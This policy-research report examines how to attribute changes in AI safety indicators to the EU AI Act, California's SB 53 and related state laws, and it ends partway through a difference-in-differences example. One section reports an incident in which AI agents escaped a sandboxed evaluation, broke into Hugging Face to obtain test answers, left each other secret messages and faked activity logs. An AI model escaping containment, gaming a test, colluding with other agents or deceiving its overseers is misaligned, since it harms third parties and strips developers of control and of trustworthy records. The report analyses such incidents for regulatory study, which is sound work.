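# Research designs for attributing changes in AI safety indicators to specific laws

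## The laws, their dates and what attribution means

Developers of the most capable AI models now have legal safety duties in two large jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws mostly require developers to assess risks, document how they manage them, and share some of this with a regulator or the public. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws that start in 2027.

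Suppose a developer publishes more safety information in 2026 than it did in 2024. The order of events doesn't show how much of the increase the law caused. Some developers published safety policies before any law required them, the models changed a great deal in those two years, and a developer under two laws may be responding to either. No published study seems to have estimated the effect of either law on a measure of safety, so for now the question is largely one of method.

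### What the law added and what would have come anyway

A *safety indicator* is a repeated measure of what developers disclose or do, how their models behave, or what incidents occur. For example, an indicator could count how many of ten items a developer publishes, such as the capability level at which it would hold back a release or the role of outside evaluators in its tests. A hypothetical developer published four of the ten in 2024 and publishes nine in 2026.

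The *counterfactual* is what the indicator would have been had the law not been passed. Say that it is seven. The change then splits in two:

9 − 4 = (9 − 7) + (7 − 4) = 2 + 3

*Attribution* means showing that the law caused a change and how much of it. Here the law added two of the five new items, and the other three would have appeared without it. The figure of seven items without the law has to be estimated, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which the legislature voted the bill down. A researcher can estimate it from a place without the law, the years before it, or a developer that it doesn't bind. Documents that give the reason for a decision can also help.

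A *confounder* is something other than the law that changes the indicator and coincides with the law, or with who is covered by it. Suppose the developer released a model in 2025 that was good at hacking, and began to publish its cyber tests because customers wanted them. That would account for one of the three items, and a before-and-after count that ignored it would credit the item to the law. Confounders can also hide an effect. If competition was making developers more secretive, the counterfactual might be three items, and the law's effect would be six, more than the whole visible change. The law's effect could even be negative, because SB 53 penalises materially false statements about risk, and a cautious legal department might respond by cutting things that the developer would otherwise have published.

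The counterfactual is a world in which the law was never passed, not one in which it was not yet in force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. A developer may have published some of its four items in late 2024 because it expected those duties. That would be an effect of the law, and a count that starts in August 2025 would miss it.

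More than one law can affect the same indicator. Suppose that the EU duties alone would have brought the developer to nine items, and that SB 53 alone would have done the same. Removing only one law leaves the indicator at nine, so the effect of each law, given the other, is zero. Removing both lowers it to seven, so their combined effect is two items. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to estimate the effect of SB 53 given the EU duties or the effect of the two laws together.

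### The EU duties

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The current text is easiest to read in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy that includes the latest changes. Article 53 requires every such provider to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it trained on. The provider must also keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The Act waives these last two duties, on documentation and on information for other companies, for a model released under a free and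 open-source licence with its weights, architecture and usage information public, unless the model falls in the higher-risk class described next. Only the training summary has to be public, so a researcher who counts public documents would miss most of the paperwork that the Act requires at this level.

Further duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training, whose number is a rough stand-in for how capable the model is. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models on other grounds or amend the threshold. Under Article 55 the provider of such a model must:

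- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers have some choice in how they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Providers may rely on the Code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither the Code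 nor such a standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, which matters for the comparisons between developers later in this report.

On the definition above, changes caused by the Code are probably attributable to the Act, even though signing is voluntary. The Act instructs the AI Office to encourage such codes and gives signatories a recognised way to meet a binding duty, so this Code probably would not exist without it. It is harder to determine what signatories would have promised in some other voluntary document.

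The duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. From 2 August 2026 it can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require mitigation, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Yet the European Commission (2026) writes that "in one important way, nothing changes in August." The AI Office had spent the preceding year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate risk, and it plans to continue these dialogues as its preferred first tool. If that is right, pressure from the regulator rose over twelve months, out of public view, and a researcher who looks for a jump on 2 August 2026 may find little even if the duties had an effect.

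General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved several other deadlines in the Act, chiefly those for high-risk AI systems, which are now December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the 2025 and 2027 dates for general-purpose models or the 10^25 presumption.

### SB 53

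California enacted SB 53 after a broader bill on frontier models failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened an expert working group, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53. The new bill adopted key elements of the group's report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

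The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, and a growing company can become one at the start of a new year because the test uses the previous year's revenue.

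| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions) | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
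| Refrain from silencing or retaliating against safety staff who report dangers or violations | All frontier developers |
| Write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Add to the transparency report summaries of risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party evaluation | Large frontier developers |
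| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally, every three months by default | Large frontier developers |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | Large frontier developers |

The law's central requirement is the framework, which must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. A developer that materially changes its framework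 must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This helps with attribution because it creates a dated record of what changed and the reason the developer gave.

Other provisions are less helpful. Developers can include the transparency report in a *system card*, which many already publish with a new model, so a card that looks the same as last year's may now fulfil a legal requirement. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. The public will get only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in January 2027. The narrow definition of an incident further limits what these summaries can reveal.

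Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. This is small compared with the EU's maximum. For a developer with exactly $500 million in revenue, 3% of turnover would be $15 million, and the gap widens as revenue grows. If developers respond in proportion to fines, the effects should be larger in Europe, though a public lawsuit by a state attorney general also harms a developer in ways other than the fine.

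### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like California's SB 53, it has two tiers, and large frontier developers must implement, publish and adhere to frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026). The revision brought the Act closer to SB 53, with penalties of at most $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that already publishes a framework under SB 53 needs to do little more to comply with RAISE, so RAISE may add almost no measurable effect to what SB 53 has already caused.

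Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Annual independent audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million must retain the auditor, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers must also publish redacted audit reports and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, compared with 15 days in California.

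Law firms' accounts of the Illinois law differ on some details. Skadden says Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins says 7 July. Wilson Sonsini (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the signing, agree that the audit duty does not apply until 2028. Wilson Sonsini also lists the duty to have a framework as delayed until then, while McDermott lists transparency reporting. The audit duty is the only one with no counterpart in California or New York, so its effect is the one a researcher has the best chance of isolating.

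The dates of all the state laws depend on Congress not overriding them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. By late November 2026 the main attempts to override state laws were that order, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, "none of them a statute" (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described comprehensive federal legislation as absent.

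The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). All three state laws deal with transparency and incident reporting, and the Illinois law also deals with audits. One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, in a Congress that Democrats will control from January.

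Even a failed attempt at pre-emption can bias a study. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original. Developers who thought in 2025 or 2026 that a state law might not last had a reason to delay compliance. If they did delay, the law's early effect would understate its effect once its future looked secure.

The dates, as they stand in early December 2026:

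| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice published |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 signed |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois SB 315 take effect; California's annual incident summaries begin |
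| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audit duty begins |

### Why disclosure and process rules might affect safety

Apart from the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks and the accompanying security requirement, little in these laws directly obliges developers to make their models safer. SB 53 sets no minimum for the thresholds or mitigations in a framework, so one can reasonably ask why it would affect safety.

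SB 53 affects developers most directly by making their own safety commitments enforceable. Before 2026, a company that published a safety policy and then ignored it risked embarrassment. Now a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty. In the findings at the start of the statute, the California Legislature says that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting was not consistent or sufficient across all developers. If so, the law should have the largest effect on developers that lagged behind, and its effect on the leaders should be on whether they follow their frameworks. But the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, and SB 53 lets them rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the change and a justification. Researchers can examine the dated revisions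 to see which effect is stronger.

A second route is that a developer required to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments must first carry them out. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews those assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. An assessment can lead the developer to delay a release, but it can also go unread by the people making the decision.

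Outside pressure also matters. The Legislature found that transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that incident reports let the government monitor risks as they emerge. Whistleblower protection supports this, because an employee who knows that a published statement is false can report it to the Attorney General. In Europe, much of this pressure comes from the AI Office, which can ask for access to the model as well as read documents. Illinois will add auditors, which Cooley (2026) describes as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that the processes work as intended.

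These are a legislature's and a law firm's reasons for expecting an effect, and neither tested them. Each also depends on the law changing a document, the document changing what staff do, and their actions changing how a model behaves or how often something goes wrong. The earlier steps are much easier to observe but provide weaker evidence about safety. In the made-up example, the developer could go from seven items to nine because of the law while running the same tests and making the same release decisions. It would then be correct to attribute the increase to the law, even though the models would be no safer. The Legislature itself was modest about this, writing that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

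## What the safety indicators record

Researchers can find an indicator for most stages between a legal duty and safety. These indicators cover published documents, internal practice, model behaviour and *precursor events*, which are incidents that cause no catastrophic harm but share early steps with a possible catastrophe.

Catastrophes are too rare for their number to show whether a law works. If SB 53 halved the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be 90% with the law (0.99^10) and 82% without it (0.98^10). Ten years without a catastrophe would be the most likely outcome either way, so it would be very weak evidence about the law's effect.

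### Published documents

Anyone can count the test results that developers publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists which results developers report for each leading model. Almost all the developers report results on shared tests of capability, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. But among seven leading models, only Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results on more than two shared tests of safety and responsibility. The 2024 and 2025 editions found the same gap.

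As Stanford HAI points out, developers run their own evaluations and adversarial tests but rarely disclose them in a form that outsiders can compare. A developer that begins to publish test results in 2026 may therefore have run the same tests for years, and another may improve its testing without publishing anything about it.

The frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires are the documents most likely to change because of the law. Some developers published voluntary versions before 2026, so a researcher can compare the same developer's documents from before and after the law took effect. Transparency index scores for developers also rest largely on public documents, so they share those documents' weakness as evidence of what developers do.

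### Internal practice

Regulators receive the best records of what developers' staff do. Large frontier developers file their regular summaries of internal-use risks with California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through its confidential *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* portal. The statute, in AGORA's copy, requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An official with access could follow a developer's practice from quarter to quarter, which no outside researcher can do.

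Public surveys cover a different population. A McKinsey survey, reported by Stanford HAI, asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 how far their organisations had put responsible AI practices in place, on a scale from one to four. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3. These scores are self-assessments, and most come from companies that use AI. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for general-purpose models were written with such companies in mind.

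Even a perfect record of practice would leave model behaviour open, since the people who decide on a release may ignore the tests.

### Model behaviour

Outsiders can test a released model without seeing the developer's files. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way with 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. They sorted the questions under the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each model answered every question as published, then in four altered versions, then inside a simulated workplace task with invented documents and some pressure to finish. Answers to the published wording don't count towards the final score, because a model may have seen that wording in training.

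Scores fall by 14 to 37 points out of 100 if each question counts by the model's worst answer instead of its average one. A law's effect on behaviour could easily be smaller than that, so the scoring rule has to stay the same when the tests are repeated each year. AI models also grade many of the answers. They agreed with human graders about as well as two humans agreed with each other, but changing the grader between years could still shift the results.

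The dashboard also lets users mix a model's capability into its score:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's result on an index of general capability, and *w* is the weight given to capability. With *w* at one half, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 40 gets a combined score of √(80 × 60), or about 69. A successor that behaves exactly as well but has a capability of 58 gets √(80 × 42), or about 58. The lower score makes sense for measuring risk, because a more capable model can do more damage. Adjusting for capability would be misleading when measuring whether a law changed behaviour, so a researcher should then set *w* to zero.

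These tests are a single snapshot, taken after the EU duties and SB 53 had both begun. They can serve as a baseline for later changes, such as the Illinois audits. Vectara's leaderboard, which tracks how often models add false information when they summarise news articles, is an example of a repeated test. The rates for the top models ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% in the 2025 edition of the AI Index and from 1.8% to 5.4% in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI notes that the two lists contain different models, so the higher rates do not necessarily show a decline in quality. A behavioural series has to follow successive models from the same developers so that changes in the list are not mistaken for changes in behaviour.

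Neither law targets errors in news summaries, so a researcher could also use the Vectara numbers as a check on a study of, say, refusals to help with weapons. If the error rate and the refusal rate improved by similar amounts around the same date, a general advance in the models would be a more likely explanation than the law.

Test results are hard to connect to a developer's documents because providers can change a model's instructions, its safety filters or the model itself without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to check that the model they were using was the one in the safety document. DeepSeek, for example, has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. Six of the nine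 also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside testing. One author did the scoring and the other audited the evidence, so a second team might score some items differently. Even so, a test run before and after a legal date may have measured two different systems under one name.

### Incident reports that begin with the law

California's critical safety incident reports begin with SB 53, because nobody had to file them before. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. That is a good reason to have the reports, but they are a poor measure of the law's own effect because there is no earlier data to compare them with. Treating the missing 2025 data as zero would make the law appear to cause incidents.

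Waiting for more years of data only partly helps, because the number of reports depends on more than the number of incidents:

reports = incidents × share that meet the definition × share that developers notice and report

Suppose 20 incidents meet the definition in 2026 and developers report a quarter of them, or five. In 2027 developers are more careful and better at reporting, so 16 incidents occur and they report half, or eight. The number of reported incidents has risen by 60%, while the number that occurred has fallen by a fifth.

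The public yearly totals, which start in January 2027, cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so the total will partly depend on how many public reports it reviews. The office can also approve a federal reporting standard as a substitute for the state's, and that standard need not require developers to notify California. If a large developer switched to it, California's total could fall even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The Attorney General will publish separate yearly totals of whistleblower reports, also starting in 2027 and also without a baseline.

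### The Hugging Face intrusion

A serious incident in July 2026 showed how much the share of incidents that meet the definition can matter. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, built on two of its models, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a computing environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

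METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to a September 2026 report in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

This was about as clear a precursor event as one could expect. The behaviours in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk include carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both, but the damage fell far short of the definition's thresholds for casualties and property loss.

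On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, causing death or injury | No reported death or injury |
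| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Damage far below the catastrophic level |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to dispute |

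Only the deception category can apply without actual harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the intrusion met all of the category's conditions. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but no public evidence at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the faked logs makes it much easier to show that this condition was met.

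They thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met too, since OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task and had not planned for an attack on a real company. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and only in this one category. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

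The remaining condition is that the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest to satisfy, because nearly every gain in capability raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, and this intrusion did limited financial harm and injured nobody. But hundreds of agents cooperating, without instructions, to break into another company is arguably strong evidence of increased risk. Snow spoke before METR published its findings, and a statement at a hearing doesn't settle what the statute means. If his reading holds, though, California's first annual total won't include the Hugging Face intrusion.

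A total of zero under SB 53 would be weak evidence that frontier AI was under control in 2026. The 18 November announcement by Governor Newsom's office, carried in Random Lengths News as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If none of these met the definition, the total would be zero despite the escapes. A zero could also mean that developers had failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." A total above zero would be more informative, because it would mean that at least one incident was severe enough to count or that at least one developer read the definition broadly.

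New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so their reports from 2027 will have the same gap. California may close it first. In September, Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how the state could widen reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). OpenAI had already called for amendments to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The expert panel that Newsom convened then recommended wider reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

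A wider definition would make the reports more useful for safety, but counts from before and after the change would not be comparable. If California reported no incidents for 2026 and thirty for a later year under new rules, the difference could come entirely from the definition. The state could prevent this by continuing to publish a separate total for incidents that meet the old definition. Researchers can't easily recalculate the 2026 count under the new definition, because the 2026 files won't contain the incidents that developers had no duty to report.

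The intrusion also suggests that better practice may not always lead to fewer incidents. It happened during a test of dangerous capabilities, and the AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing for the most capable models. A law that leads developers to run more of these tests might cause more escapes, at least until they contain the tests better. Public benchmark scores would also have been poor predictors of this intrusion, because one of the models was unreleased and OpenAI had turned off the usual filters.

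### Public incident databases

Public knowledge of such incidents depends largely on what companies disclose. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, which didn't show that other developers had none. By September, Meta had also disclosed incidents, and Reuters had linked OpenAI to an undisclosed one in May involving a German website, according to Mission Local. A tally of these disclosures would rise if developers became more candid or journalists looked harder. Even METR and its partner, Redwood Research, had limited access. OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity and asked them not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, and they agreed.

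General databases of AI incidents have longer histories. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Human editors check each submission, which makes the entries more reliable but slows the work. Coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

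Many entries in these databases have little to do with the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 are a chatbot that produced antisemitic posts, romance scams that used deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake shopping websites. SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk duties could work perfectly without affecting most such cases.

The totals also grow with the use of AI. If use doubled in a year in which incidents rose by 55%, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78). In the McKinsey survey data, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in each of 2024 and 2025, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Affected organisations may have had more incidents, or they may have become better at noticing them.

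Almost all of the rise from 233 to 362 incidents came before the laws could have affected it. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, and the EU duties applied only from August 2025. If the same growth rate continued, 2026 would bring about 560 incidents. Even if a law prevented a hundred of them, the total would still rise by about a quarter. The editors also add incidents to past years, so a researcher needs to save a dated copy of the database before comparing years.

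### The indicators compared

| Indicator | Start and frequency | Coverage | Sensitivity to the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety test results published with models (Stanford HAI) | Yearly; the 2024 edition already reported the gap | Seven leading models in 2026 | Moderate: SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments but no particular benchmark |
| SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports | Required since 1 January 2026; some voluntary versions earlier | Frameworks from large frontier developers, reports from all frontier developers | High, though a document can change while practice stays the same |
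| Summaries of risks from internal use | 2026, every three months by default | Large frontier developers; confidential | High, but only officials can see them |
| Systemic-risk benchmark scores (Emmerson and colleagues) | One snapshot in 2026 | 18 models, 19 benchmarks | Indirect; no reading from before the laws |
| False information in news summaries (Vectara) | Repeated; two yearly readings with different models | 15 top models in the latest reading | Very low, so useful as a check |
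| Critical safety incidents in California | Incidents from 2026; first yearly total due 1 January 2027 | Incidents that meet the narrow definition; anonymised totals | The law creates the series, so it has no baseline |
| EU serious-incident reports | August 2025 for new models | Models with systemic risk; reports go to the AI Office | The law requires them, so they have no earlier baseline either |
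| AI Incident Database | Launched 2020; yearly totals, with later revisions | Harms and near-harms of all kinds, mostly from English-language media | Low |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Monthly totals since 2020 | News reports in many languages | Low |

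## Comparing jurisdictions when one model serves the whole world

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a law by measuring how much an indicator changed in a place that doesn't have it. This method is unreliable for frontier AI because developers sell the same model in most countries, so a law in one place can change the product in all of them. Understanding this problem can help researchers find comparisons that might work.

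### The basic comparison

Economists call the method *difference-in-differences*. It subtracts the change among the untreated from the change among the treated over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that relies on real events instead of random assignment.

Imagine two countries whose chatbot makers sell only at home. Country A passes a law requiring safety tests, and country B doesn't. Researchers put the same harmful requests to the chatbots in both countries and record the failure rate, the share of requests the chatbots help with.

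| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (law) | 40% | 28% | −12 points |
| Country B (no law) | 44% | 39% | −5 points |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −7 points |

As a formula:

estimate = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before) = (28 − 40) − (39 − 44) = −7

Country B's rate fell by 5 points without any law, so the assumed counterfactual for Country A is a fall from 40% to 35%. A's rate fell to 28%, so the estimated effect of the law is a further reduction of 7 points. The two countries can start at different levels because the formula uses only the changes in their rates.

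The calculation relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the law both countries would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, because A passed the law. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) gives two further conditions. First, treated places must not respond before the law begins, which is doubtful for EU duties that developers knew about a year ahead. Second, one place's outcome must not depend on whether another place has the law. Global models violate this second condition, which is easy to overlook because the standard notation assumes it without stating it.

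Earlier years offer an indirect check on the parallel trends assumption. If the failure rate had been falling by 3 points a year in both countries, the assumption would look plausible. If A's rate had instead been falling by 6 points a year and B's by 3, and that difference in trends had continued, A would have reached 32% without the law, and the law's effect would be 4 points instead of 7.

Passing this check is weak reassurance. Roth and colleagues point out that such tests often have too little statistical power to detect a real difference in trends, and that keeping only the analyses that pass introduces bias. They describe an alternative, which is to assume that the gap in trends after the law was no larger than the largest gap before it. If that gap is at most 3 points either way, the law in the example lowered the failure rate by 4 to 10 points. This range reflects what the data from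 earlier years can support better than a single number would.

The choice of scale also matters. Suppose B's failure rate had fallen from 10% to 5%. If A would have fallen by the same 5 points without the law, it should have gone from 40% to 35%, and its actual rate of 28% suggests the law lowered failures by 7 points. If A's rate would have halved as B's did, it should have reached 20%, and the law appears to have raised failures by 8 points. Roth and colleagues note that trends that are parallel in levels are generally not parallel in logarithms, and vice versa. Failure rates in AI testing often differ several-fold between places, so researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

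### Places that adopt rules at different times

The EU duties began in August 2025, SB 53 in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws follow in January 2027. Economists call this *staggered adoption*. For years they analyzed it with a regression called two-way fixed effects, which gives each place its own baseline, gives each date a shift common to all places, and estimates a single effect of having the law in force. This reproduces the calculation above when there are two places and one start date, but the estimate can be badly wrong when there are several start dates.

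This example has two regions, again with separate local developers. The table gives the average number of safety items that developers publish. Without any law, the average would have stayed at four in both regions. The early region's law begins in year 2 and the late region's in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Late region | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The law adds two items in the early region at first and eight a year later, and it adds two in the late region. The average effect is four items, but the regression gives −1.

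The regression gets −1 by averaging two comparisons. The first compares the early region with the late one from year 1 to year 2, when the late region has no law yet, and correctly gives an effect of +2. The second uses the early region as the comparison for the late one from year 2 to year 3. The late region gains two items, but the early region gains six as the effect of its own law grows, so the result is 2 − 6 = −4. Econometricians call this a "forbidden comparison" because the comparison group already has the law. The average of +2 and −4 is −1, so the estimate is negative even though the law helped in every region and every year.

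AI rules could plausibly have effects that grow over time like this, because the AI Office held private talks with providers for a year before it could enforce the EU duties.

Newer methods drop the forbidden comparisons. One compares each newly covered place only with places that don't yet have the law. Another fits a statistical model to the uncovered places and years, then uses it to predict what the covered ones would have looked like without the law. Both need uncovered places, and the example has none in year 3, so researchers could recover only the +2 from year 2.

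It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull 2026) used AI agents to re-run 1,430 staggered analyses from 116 economics papers. The older regression and the newer methods disagreed on the sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons. Much of the disagreement was noise, and Hull estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio 2026) followed the same protocol for two business journals and found sign changes in 25.1% of comparisons with one newer method and 18.0% with another. These changes were concentrated in a few kinds of study, including those in which every unit eventually received the treatment.

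Many countries have no law on frontier models, but they are useful comparisons for countries that do only if the laws elsewhere don't affect them.

### When the law's effect travels with the model

Suppose the EU has a safety law and Brazil doesn't, and a developer serves one model in both. To comply with the law, the developer retrains the model, and its failure rate falls from 40% to 30%. Brazilians use the same model, so the failure rate in Brazil also falls from 40% to 30%.

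estimate = (30 − 40) − (30 − 40) = 0

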